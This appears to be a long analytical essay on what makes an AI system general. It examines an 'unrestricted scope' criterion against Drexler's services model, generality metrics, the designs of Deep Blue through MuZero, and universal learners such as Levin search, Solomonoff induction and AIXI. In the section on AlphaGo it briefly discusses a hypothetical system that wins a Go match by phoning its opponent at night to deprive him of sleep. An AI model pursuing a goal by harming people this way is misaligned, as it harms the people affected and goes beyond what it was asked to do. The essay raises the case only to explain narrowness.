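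At Drexler's talk, someone asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful than a system with only one of them. Drexler found general learning algorithms very plausible, but he thought that their competence depended on what people trained them to do. Training one system on everything at once made no sense to him, because he couldn't see what single reward would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot. He regarded these as separate tasks, each with its own training. On this view, a general learner might never become competent at everything, because nobody had trained it for everything.

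Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which is close to the criterion of unrestricted scope, although he locates this ability in a collection of AI services and not in a single agent. But "learning capacity" can mean either how fast a system learns or how far it can get, and the criterion concerns only how far it can get. By that measure, a system whose score slowly approaches 100 percent has more learning capacity than one whose score quickly levels off near 60 percent.

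### Against a single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that there is no single line running from narrow systems through human-level systems to superintelligence, although many discussions of AI place them on one. To rank systems by general intelligence, someone would have to divide all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the scores. The paper argues that any way of doing this is arbitrary and that another, equally plausible way could give a very different result.

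Even with only two types of task, the ranking of two systems by average score can depend on how the types are weighted. Suppose one system scores 100 in arithmetic and 20 in vision, and another scores 40 in arithmetic and 70 in vision. The first system's average is higher, 60 to 55, if both types count equally, but lower, about 47 to 60, if vision counts double.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that far exceed humans at some tasks and fall far short at others. Her examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which outdid people in several ways but struggled with basic tasks such as counting. She uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. To turn a savant system into a strict AGI, engineers would have to remove its deficits and make it worse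 at whatever it does better than humans. They have little reason to do that, so people who are waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning of superintelligence may never get that warning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence", partly because many autistic people object to the stereotypes attached to "savant". They also go further than Schneider's point about strict AGI by denying that there is a single scale of intelligence. If there were one, a system that went from below humans to above them would have to pass the human level at some point, even if its mix of skills never looked human.

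An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no human would make, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this doesn't show the system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. Nor, they argue, does a high IQ score show that a machine has the other abilities that might accompany such a score in a person. The unrestricted-scope criterion supports the same caution, since a mistake is a fact about current performance. But it treats permanent mistakes much more severely. If the classifier's architecture guaranteed that it would confuse some strawberries with poodles however long it trained, and another possible system could tell them apart, the classifier would fail the criterion on that ground alone. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would count this as one of the many blind spots that every intelligence has.

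Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the use of information to reach goals, and consider it more general the more kinds of goals it can reach in more kinds of environments. On their view, generality therefore varies by degree along a vast number of dimensions, with no privileged threshold between narrow and general. Unrestricted scope is a threshold, so either their view is wrong or the criterion needs a reason why it isn't arbitrary.

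The criterion of unrestricted scope avoids the argument against a single scale because it doesn't depend on how domains are weighted. For each domain, we can divide the best performance a system can reach by the best possible score, then average these ratios using any weights that give every domain some importance. The average is 1 if the system has no ceiling and less than 1 if it has one anywhere, so people who disagree about every weight will still agree about which systems have unrestricted scope. But the criterion doesn't rank two systems that both have ceilings, and there the argument against a single scale applies in full. If every system that anyone could build had a ceiling in some obscure domain, the criterion would put a chess program and a far more versatile machine in the same class, and we would need degrees of generality to distinguish them.

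A property that comes in degrees can still have a threshold. Turing compared minds with an atomic pile, in which each neutron may set off others. He thought that in most human minds an idea gives rise to less than one further idea on average, so the activity dies away. If the average is 0.9, a single idea leads to ten in all, counting itself, and if it is 0.99, to a hundred. The average can rise smoothly, but once it reaches 1 the expected total has no limit. Turing rightly said that this was not a convincing argument about minds, but it does illustrate such a threshold. Yudkowsky similarly argues that even if no mind is perfectly general and minds differ only by degrees, the gap between humans and chimpanzees could still be special.

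### Generality as a sharp drop in success

Some researchers have tried to measure generality separately from ability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) begins by comparing two calculators. One can multiply only even numbers, and nobody would call it very general. The other is an ordinary pocket calculator, which still seems general for multiplication because it fails only on numbers with too many digits. On this view, an agent is general if it solves nearly all problems up to some level of difficulty.

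To turn this into a number, they sort problems by difficulty and measure how much the agent's scores vary among problems of the same difficulty. If σ²(h) is the variance of the scores at difficulty h, generality is

γ = 1 / Σ σ²(h),

where the sum runs over all levels of difficulty. In their example, agent A solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, and agent B does the same up to difficulty 2. At any given level, an agent's scores are all 1 or all 0, so every variance is zero and γ is infinite for both agents. A is clearly more capable, since it solves everything that B solves and more, but both have maximal generality.

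An agent C that solves half the problems at each of ten levels would have the same overall success rate as A. But C's variance would be 0.25 at every level, so the variances would sum to 2.5 and γ would be only 0.4. Like the even-number calculator, C may fail at a whole class of problems, including easy ones.

The formula has an awkward consequence. An agent D that failed every problem up to difficulty 5 and solved every problem from there to 10 would also have zero variance at each level, and so infinite generality. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use a definition that avoids this. They plot the agent's average success ψ(h) against difficulty h and compute

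capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh,

spread = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality = 1/spread.

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. M grows when the agent's successes are on harder problems, so for a given capability the spread is smallest when the agent's successes are all on the easiest problems. For A, Ψ is 5 and M is 12.5, which gives a spread of √(25 − 25) = 0.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
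|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| B | everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| C | half of everything up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| D | only difficulties 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

A and B still tie, and D now comes last. B is roughly what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have in mind when they ask whether a general assistant could be limited to a wide range of simple things.

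They also tested whether capability and generality vary together. Among 496 people who solved maze puzzles, the correlation between capability and a rescaled version of generality was 0.03. In a test where 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard series but missed easy ones with a different pattern. For object recognition by humans, monkeys and neural networks, however, the correlation was 0.92. The researchers suspect that the small range of difficulties in that experiment may explain the high correlation.

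These figures also depend on the measure of difficulty. For 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the correlation was −0.32 with one measure and 0.11 with another. The problem is worse across many domains, because someone has to decide, for example, which chess problem is as hard as a given translation.

The measure is still in use. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators of language models should assess generality instead of intelligence, and they too define generality as the reciprocal of spread. But they compute spread around the average difficulty of the problems an agent solves. By their formula, A's generality is 0.31 and B's is 1.22, so the agent that can do less is rated more general. Their version therefore depends on capability, which the measure was meant to exclude.

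None of these formulas can show whether an agent has a ceiling, because they describe its success across difficulties at one time. B's scores might come from a calculator with a two-digit display or from a pupil who has reached chapter two. Both get infinite generality, although the pupil, unlike the calculator, may have no ceiling. A learner with no ceiling can also have low generality. For example, a child who has had many chess lessons and no French will solve some hard problems and fail some easy ones until her education evens out. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recognise a "potential" sense of general intelligence, the capacity to learn skills in diverse domains, and think that their measure could extend to it if the tasks tested learning. Their experiments cover only skills that the subjects already had. A test of learning would be more relevant to the criterion, but it would still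 have to stop after some amount of practice.

### Whether unlimited improvement must end in superhuman performance

A system that can improve without a ceiling in every domain might eventually overtake people in all of them. If so, a general intelligence below human level would only be a superhuman one at an early stage, and generality and superhuman performance would differ only in when a system reaches them.

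The objection is partly right. People are possible systems, so B(d) can't be lower than H(d), and a system with unrestricted scope can get arbitrarily close to B(d). Where the best humans fall short of the best possible score, some finite amount of resources would therefore let the system outperform them. But the criterion doesn't imply that the system will ever get that amount.

Suppose a learner errs in half of all cases after 10 rounds of practice, and its error rate halves whenever its total practice grows tenfold. It errs in 25 percent of cases after 100 rounds and 12.5 percent after 1,000. It has no ceiling, because its error rate falls towards zero. If the best humans err in 5 percent of cases, the learner needs about 21,000 rounds to match them, which takes 57 years at one round a day. If its owners switch it off after ten years, it will still err in more than 8 percent of cases,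 so it will never have become superhuman, although it could have with more practice.

The criterion allows a separate amount of resources for each domain, but a real system has to divide its time among them. If fifty domains each took 57 years of practice and the learner could practise only one at a time, it would need 2,850 years to match people in all of them, and by then it might have lost its skill in the first. A system that can overtake people in any one domain may therefore be unable to overtake them in every domain within its lifetime.

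Generality and superhuman performance would remain different properties even with unlimited resources. Any two systems with unrestricted scope can reach the same performance in every domain, because both can reach the best possible. If people had unrestricted scope, a machine that also had it could outperform them only by learning faster or by having more practice, time or memory.

Machines, though, may quickly reach the level of performance they are capable of. Drexler notes that AI systems can pool the experience of indefinitely many copies and acquire new skills by download, while people gather experience one life at a time and pass it on by teaching. If 10,000 copies of the slow learner practised in parallel and pooled what they learned, it would get its 21,000 rounds in a little over two days.

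## What confines a narrow system to its task

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each beat a world champion at one game and could do nothing else, but different parts of their designs confined them. To find those parts, one can pick a new domain and list what engineers would have to rebuild before the system could make any progress there. Go and shogi (Japanese chess) are good tests for a chess computer because, like chess, they have two players who take turns on a board and hide nothing from each other. A part that would need replacing even for these games would almost certainly need replacing for translation, too.

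### Deep Blue, part by part

Deep Blue ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 custom chess chips. These chips kept track of the position, generated moves, scored positions and controlled part of the search.

The board representation could hold chess pieces on 64 squares. Go has 361 points, and shogi has 81 squares plus a stock of captured pieces that players can put back on the board as their own, so neither game's positions would fit. The move generator would also need replacing, because it produced moves for pieces that slide, jump and capture, whereas a Go stone stays where the player puts it until the opponent captures it.

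The evaluation function held most of the chess knowledge. Its designers tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books, along with terms to counter known weaknesses of chess computers, and they left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. Stockfish, a later chess program with a similar design, scores a position by adding up weighted features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes typical features, including the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure, the safety of the king, and whether a player still has both bishops. Go has no kings, pawns or bishops, so these features could not be used to score a Go position.

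The search looks easier to reuse. Alpha-beta search follows moves and replies, and abandons a line as soon as it has proved that another is at least as good. This works in any game like chess where one player's gain is the other's loss. But Stockfish's search also contains chess-specific features. It looks further ahead after a check, and it skips some lines on the assumption that making a move is nearly always better than passing. It also consults a table of perfect play for positions with up to six or seven pieces, which would be no use in shogi because captured pieces return to play, so the game never runs short of them.

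If engineers replaced everything in Deep Blue that was specific to chess, only fast hardware and a search method that others had invented decades earlier would remain. Deep Blue could not have replaced any of the chess-specific parts itself, because it had no learning rule.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In 2016, AlphaGo moved much of the game knowledge from hand-written formulas into neural networks, which suggested moves and estimated who was winning. The networks first learned from records of human games, and their inputs included features of Go that people had worked out. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped both the human games and those features. It started with random play and learned only from games against itself.

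AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that the rules of Go stay the same if someone rotates or reflects the board. Each position therefore has eight equivalent versions, so the program could turn one training example into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns only move forward and castling differs between kingside and queenside. When Silver and colleagues generalised the program into AlphaZero, they stopped using symmetry. They also replaced the probability of winning with the expected result, since chess games can end in a draw. They no longer tuned the search separately for each game, except for the amount of random noise that made the program try unusual moves.

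AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of the 100 games in their match. But people still had to rebuild its inputs and outputs for each game:

| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Input grids describing the position | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves the network can express | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Noise setting | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
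| Training time to overtake an earlier program | 8 hours | 4 hours | under 2 hours |

The chess inputs include grids for castling rights and for the number of moves without progress, which both reflect particular rules of chess. Some of this detail was only a convenience. When Silver and colleagues replaced the structured output for chess and shogi with a plain list of moves, the programs trained a little more slowly but ended up playing almost as well. Someone still had to write the list. AlphaZero also needed a complete program of the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result.

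MuZero replaced the rules inside the search with a model that it learned. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

s⁰ = h(past observations),

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ),

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The function h turns what has happened so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state s⁰. Given a hidden state and an imagined action aᵏ, g predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward rᵏ. From any hidden state, f predicts which actions look promising, pᵏ, and how well things will turn out, vᵏ. The search runs entirely on these hidden states. They don't have to resemble a board, because training only optimizes the accuracy of rᵏ, pᵏ and vᵏ.

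With this model, MuZero did not need the rules to update imagined positions. It also did not need a list of legal moves for those positions, because the network quickly learned not to predict moves that never occurred in training. The search could run past the end of a game, where the network learned to keep predicting the same result. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go.

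The rules still supplied the legal moves in the actual position, and people still designed an input and a move format for each board game. For chess, the researchers had to give the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly.

The Atari experiments came closer to removing the need for rebuilding. MuZero played 57 video games using the same input and output format. In each game, it received the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them, then chose one of 18 joystick actions. Nobody had to redesign it between Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and a human tester scores 100 percent, MuZero's median score was about 2,041 percent.

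In the main tests, MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human score was 4,753. That game requires a long series of correct actions before it awards any points, and a learner that never comes across a reward has little to learn from. More play might fix this, so the zero does not prove a fixed limit on its performance. MuZero also gained almost nothing in Atari from searching beyond about 100 imagined steps per move, whereas in Go it kept improving when it searched for a hundred times longer than in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its learned model was less accurate in Atari. They increased only the search time of an already trained network, so this plateau does not show a fixed limit either.

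The function g gives exactly one next state for each action, so the search cannot plan separately for different dice rolls. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to later work, and their method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Why AlphaGo could not make a phone call

Yudkowsky's example of the late-night phone call to Lee Sedol involves several of these restrictions at once. In a real match, the final position depends on much more than the rules of Go, including how well the human player slept and whether his car got him there on time. A general system trying to win might learn that its opponent is human, that a ringing phone wakes people, and that some internet services can place calls. Yudkowsky points out that the plan depends on all of these domains, so knowledge of phones is useless to a system that cannot learn about people.

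AlphaGo could not have tried to win by keeping its opponent awake with phone calls. It could output only a point on the board or a pass. Adding the ability to make calls would not have been enough, because its inputs described only the game of Go and did not show whether the opponent was tired. Its search also worked out the effects of actions from the rules of Go, in which phone calls have no effect. More training of the same kind would not have helped, because AlphaGo learned from game records and from playing against versions of itself, and neither contained any information about sleep.

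If MuZero's designers added "telephone the opponent" to its list of actions, and it played many thousands of games against people, its model could come to predict better results after a call, because the model is not tied to the rules of Go. But the designers would have to think of adding that action themselves.

How much engineers have to rebuild also depends on how much work two domains have in common. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants a program that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The two tasks are so similar that engineers would have to add a part to stop the program from driving red cars. Go turned out to have much less in common with other domains. Some people had seriously predicted that superhuman Go play would require general AI, but AlphaGo achieved it without anything that could learn about phones or sleep.

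### A general architecture and a narrow model

AlphaZero used the same learning method to master chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) suggests that the structure of these networks must contain some element of general learning, but notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go at all, because its final layer had 4,672 outputs for chess moves and none for placing a stone.

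A different network design removes some of this barrier. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) reports experiments with networks that can handle boards of different sizes because they apply the same small pattern detectors all over the board and then pool the results. The researchers trained the networks on one game and moved the weights to another. In several cases the network played the new game very well without further training, especially when it moved from a smaller game to a larger one. In many others, the old weights helped after some additional training, even when the games differed in more than board size or shape. But sometimes the old weights did harm that additional training did not undo. A network trained on one game is therefore not always confined to it, and how well it transfers depends on both its design and the pair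 of games.

A transformer trained only on the written records of millions of chess games is a harder case for the criterion. It can play by predicting the next move, but nothing in its design is specific to chess, and the same design trained on French novels would write French. Because this model was trained only on chess, it can respond to a question in French only with a chess move.

Whether it is narrow depends on what one takes the system to be:

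| What one judges | What can change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture with its learning rule | the weights | not confined to chess |
| The trained model with its weights frozen | nothing | confined to chess |
| The frozen model with a notebook and other tools | the notes and what the tools return | still confined to chess |
| The developers' whole process | any part | as wide as the process can reach |

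The first verdict means only that a transformer isn't confined to chess, not that its scope is unrestricted, since it may have ceilings in other domains.

The second verdict depends as much on the model's frozen weights as on its chess training. If the learning rule kept running while someone fed the model French, the weights would begin to change, and the transfer experiments suggest that the chess training might help or hinder learning French. The input format may also be a barrier, because a model limited to chess symbols can't accept ordinary French text. Someone could use the 64 squares as a code for letters, and a model that was still learning could then train on the encoded French, but it would depend on that person to encode it.

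Tools make no difference to this model because it has never learned to use any. Given a notebook, it would only write chess moves in it. But a frozen part does not always make the whole system narrow. A universal Turing machine, for example, has a fixed control unit but can run any program. So a frozen model that could write useful notes and follow them later might acquire new skills without changing its weights, as language models do to some extent when they work from instructions.

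The last verdict covers much more than a chess program. If we judge the whole process, the system includes the researchers, and it can produce a French model next month by training a new transformer. Most of its generality might come from the researchers.

### Generality in a process

Drexler argues that a process can be general even if none of its products are. In software, developing a capability means implementing a system that has it, and the system that does the implementing can remain unchanged. He sees no need to apply to software the distinction between learning to program and programming a machine, which seems natural for people because their learning happens inside a skull.

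On this view, a collection of AI services could keep extending its range even if no service rewrote itself. Suppose a client asks for a translator of ancient Greek. One service discusses what the client needs, a second designs the translator and a third trains it. Others criticise the result, try to make it fail, test it before release and use experience to upgrade it. The finished translator only translates. Drexler describes the collection's general capacity as a pool of functions that services can provide together, "not itself a thing or an agent".

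He imagines a coordinated pool of AI resources that could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss its work in ordinary conversation, design spacecraft, and automate the development of the next AI systems. He thinks people would be inclined to say that general AI had arrived, even though no single component resembled a mind. He also sees no advantage in combining all this in one agent, because drawing a conceptual boundary around a system "does not simplify its contents". The agent would still have to do the same jobs, and engineers would have to integrate them more tightly.

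By the same argument, if a boundary doesn't change what the services do, it can be drawn around the whole pool and the criterion applied there. A pool that could develop only translators and board-game players would be narrow, however many it developed. It also matters who develops the services. People who only request services and judge the results are like a pupil's teachers, but if they design the services, part of the pool's range comes from them.

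Drexler revisited his 2019 report after the language model GPT-4 appeared. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown that a single technology could translate, summarise, converse, answer medical questions and write code. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his case that one general system would be more complex than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

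He still considered the services model a good description of how AI develops. Companies adapted general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, which he took as a sign that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers also used language models to produce training data for other models, so AI was contributing to its own development even though no model modified itself. His central idea still holds after the concession, since a process can be general even if a single model can be too. But language models make it harder to justify looking only at the process on the ground that individual systems will be specialised.

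### Which changes count as the system's own

Suppose that engineers replace Deep Blue's evaluation function with a neural network, its chess chips with ordinary processors, and its search with a language model, but keep the name. If all this counts as Deep Blue improving, then Deep Blue can learn French, so can a pocket calculator, and every program is as general as the people who might work on it.

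Forbidding all change also fails, because learning changes the learner. A child who learns French changes physically, since her brain has to store the words, and a network that learns Go changes its weights. If any change made a learner a different system, no system could learn and remain the same system, so no learner could have unrestricted scope.

A workable rule is to count a change as the system's improvement when it comes from the system's own learning, even if people supply the resources. None of the new parts in the Deep Blue example count, because engineers installed them. The child's French counts, even though a teacher chose the textbook.

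Retraining by a developer is a good test of this rule because the developer and the learning algorithm both contribute. Suppose a developer unfreezes the chess transformer and trains it on French. The developer picks the texts and starts the computer, but the learning algorithm changes the weights. If the system includes that algorithm, it learned French itself, with the developer as its teacher. If the system is only the frozen model, the algorithm lies outside it, and retraining produces a different model. The rule gives a clear answer in both cases, but only once the system is specified.

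AlphaZero's move from chess to Go failed the test both because researchers built new inputs and outputs and because training restarted from random weights, so nothing the chess network had learned carried over. With any one set of inputs and outputs, AlphaZero could learn only one game. The Atari version of MuZero does better because the same untrained system can learn any of the 57 games through the same screen and joystick. However, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it separately on each game, so their results do not show whether one network could learn the games in succession without losing its ability to play the earlier ones.

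Each program from AlphaGo to MuZero could learn in more domains than the one before, but researchers removed the restrictions, so the sequence does not count as one system widening its own scope. The same caution applies to any product that gets broader with each release.

Upgrades that pool the experience of many copies are harder to classify. In the arrangement Drexler describes, developers train the improved version centrally and then distribute it, so no individual copy learns anything. If the central training follows the same procedure each time, the improvement belongs to a larger system made up of the copies and the training service. If engineers also redesign the network for the new version, that part of the improvement belongs to them. A real release may well contain both kinds of improvement, in which case the credit can only be divided between the larger system and the engineers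 under this rule.

The rule is least clear when a system builds another system. A person who hires an interpreter can hold a conversation in French but has not learned French. In the same way, a program that writes a translation program has not learned to translate, although Drexler would call the distinction artificial for software. One could count the new program if it becomes part of the old system, which can then use it in later tasks, but not if only others use it. If a system can rewrite its own learning rule, that rule is no longer part of the fixed architecture. The architecture is whatever still limits the rewriting, and any ceiling on the system's abilities would have to come from those limits.

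## Universal learners and the cost of learning anything

The criterion of unrestricted scope credits a system with whatever its own learning achieves, but sets no limit on how long the learning may take. A critic can therefore object that the criterion is too easy to meet. A machine that tried every combination in turn would eventually open any safe, but nobody would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007) raised this problem in *Universal Intelligence* when discussing definitions based on the capacity to acquire new abilities. They wrote that dealing with a task in the very long run might not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work.

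Mathematicians have extended this idea far beyond safe-cracking. A *universal learner* is a procedure proven to learn every pattern in some very large class, given enough resources.

### Levin search

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, starts with two methods for solving the same problem. If nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes twice as long as the faster method alone, which is worthwhile if the other would have taken a thousand times longer. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, does the same with every possible program.

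A program is a string of binary digits, or bits, and a program of l bits gets a share 2^−l of the computing time. A three-bit program gets an eighth and a ten-bit program about a thousandth. (The programs have to be in a code where none is the beginning of another, or the shares would add up to more than the whole.) Whenever a program prints an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first answer that passes. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on the total time:

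T ≤ 2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer),

where p is any program that solves the problem and l(p) is its length. The factor 2^l(p) doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If p finds the factors of large numbers, for example, the factor is the same for a thirty-digit number as for a thousand-digit one.

Levin search is computable, so an ordinary computer can run it. It needs a way to check answers, which rules out domains such as conversation. But if answers can be checked and some program produces a correct one, the search will find a correct answer, however hard the puzzle is. For example, it can find a number that matches the published hash of a random 300-digit number, since any guess can be checked by hashing it.

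Levin search is also too slow to be useful for almost all of the problems it can solve. Suppose the shortest program that solves a puzzle has 100 bits, about as many as it takes to store a twelve-letter word. The search may then take 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, times as long as the program itself. If the program and the check together take a single step, a computer that does 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, could need up to 1.3 × 10^12 seconds, or 40,000 years. If they take a million steps, it could need 40 billion years. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), a version that runs the programs in turn, with a time limit that doubles after every round, has a factor of 2^(l+1) for a program of l bits, so it could take twice as long. The basic search also starts each new puzzle from scratch.

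Hutter replaced the huge factor with a factor of 5. His procedure searches through all proofs for ones showing that some program solves the problem within some time limit, and it runs the fastest program proved so far. This also works for problems whose answers are hard to check, as long as the problems can be specified exactly. But the proof search adds a fixed delay that grows with 2^(L+1), where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is a couple of lines of text, 2^(L+1) has 302 digits. Hutter calls his constants "tremendous", though he notes that Levin search has been applied successfully with care. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Levin search has also inspired very practical methods, but these search only a limited space of programs and so give up universality.

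### Solomonoff induction

Many domains offer no way to check an answer until it is too late to change it. A forecaster, for example, has to predict the weather before it arrives. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction for problems like this. It takes a sequence of binary digits and gives a probability for the next one. Since binary digits can encode anything from temperatures to text, the method applies to a wide range of problems.

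The method considers every computable rule that might be producing the digits, including rules that involve chance. Each rule starts with a weight of about 2^−l, where l is the length in bits of the program that computes it. As digits come in, each rule's weight falls according to how badly it predicted them, and the forecast is the weighted average of what the rules predict. In symbols, if rule i has starting weight wᵢ and gives the digits x so far the probability μᵢ(x), then

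M(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x), and the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose the digits so far are 010101 and only two rules fit: "repeat 01 forever", which has a ten-bit program, and "print 010101, then 1s forever", which has a fifteen-bit program. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the method gives a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent, that the next digit is 0. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits and is eliminated.

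Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that if a computable rule produces the digits, the method's forecasts converge, with probability 1, to the probabilities that rule would give. The paper also gives a bound on the loss from learning. The loss on each forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that occurred, so a probability of one half adds one bit and lower probabilities add more. The method's total loss exceeds that of any rule i by at most −log₂ wᵢ bits, however long the sequence runs.

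If a 100-bit program determines every digit, the total is at most 100 bits, so the method can give the true digit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times. But Levin search might need 2^100 steps to find that program, which could take tens of thousands of years.

No computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, and Turing's result about halting means that no general procedure can identify all of them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable substitute can be just as universal. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a very short version of the argument. Given any computable predictor, a program can have it guess the first digit of a sequence, write down the opposite, show it that digit, and repeat the process for each later digit. The resulting sequence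 is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong, even though a second program could predict them all by running the first predictor and reversing its guesses.

The ceiling formula gives the first predictor a reachable performance of zero in a domain where the best possible performance is 100 percent. Drawing the test cases late solved the problem of built-in answers to hash puzzles, but it doesn't help here. Each sequence could start with fresh random digits and contradict the predictor from then on, and the predictor would still be wrong on all of them. Stone's nearest-neighbour rule avoids this problem only because its cases come independently from an unchanging source, so old examples stay relevant.

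Legg's proof, which makes the criterion look impossible to meet, applies to predictors that determine for themselves when to stop calculating and answer. The formula for reachable performance instead treats computing time as a resource supplied from outside. A computer can produce a series of estimates that converge on Solomonoff's forecast, although one can't tell from the estimates how close they are. For any computable sequence and any margin of error, the forecast is good enough after some amount of data, and the estimate is then close enough to the forecast after some amount of computing time. So a program that keeps refining its estimate until someone stops it has no ceiling on how well it can predict any computable sequence.

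However, nobody can reliably decide when to stop the program. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable procedure makes the decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor and is no longer universal, and if no computable procedure can make it, the ideal method isn't really within reach. The objection therefore still holds in full. The program meets the criterion for this enormous class of domains, but nobody can know when to trust its output.

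Some predictors are compromises between the ideal method and an ordinary predictor. For any n, Legg shows how to build a computable predictor that eventually learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. Such a predictor must itself be at least about n bits long, so computable predictors can keep widening their scope only by becoming more complex.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only watches. Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. At each turn AIXI does the following:

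1. It considers every computable environment that might have produced the history so far, and gives the simpler ones more weight.
2. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring in each of those environments, and averages the results by weight.
3. It takes the first action of the best course, sees what happens, and starts again.

Legg and Hutter report a proof that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in every environment where a general agent can manage this. A game they describe for another purpose shows why that condition matters. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says "Yes" gets the note, and a player who says "No" loses it. A sensible player soon says "Yes" every time, but on the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern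 might survive. No general agent could have learned to say "No" in time, so failing this game counts against an agent only if a single rigged game counts as a domain.

AIXI is not computable, for the same reasons as Solomonoff's method. Hutter also designed a version that is at least as good as any other agent limited to time t and size l. It needs computing time on the order of t × 2^l, so for agents of 100 bits the factor 2^l is again about 10^30.

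### Scoring an agent across all environments

Legg and Hutter turned the mathematics around and used it to measure agents. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and made it exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent: a rule that chooses each action from the history so far |
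| μ | an environment: a rule that gives the chances of each observation and reward |
| E | the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| K(μ) | the complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^−K(μ) | the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that π can expect in μ |
| Υ(π) | the universal intelligence of π |

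Deep Blue gets a very low score, since it scores nothing outside chess and chess is too complex to have much weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, this learner repeats the action that has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because so many environments have some pattern it can use.

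Up to this point the formula and the criterion of unrestricted scope seem to agree. But the simple learner has obvious limits. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, up and down, that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The learner's table doesn't record its previous action, so it can never learn to alternate. Under the formula, this failure only lowers the learner's score.

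The same environment shows how a learner with no limit on what it can learn can still do badly. The reward in round k is 2^−k, so an agent that gets no reward for ten rounds and then alternates perfectly forever collects only 2^−11 + 2^−12 + … = 2^−10, about a thousandth of what was available. Legg and Hutter intended something like this. They took intelligence to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows, and wanted environments to set the time limits through their rewards.

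An agent can also get an excellent score even if it can learn nothing in almost all environments, as long as it excels in the simple ones. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those with 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score.

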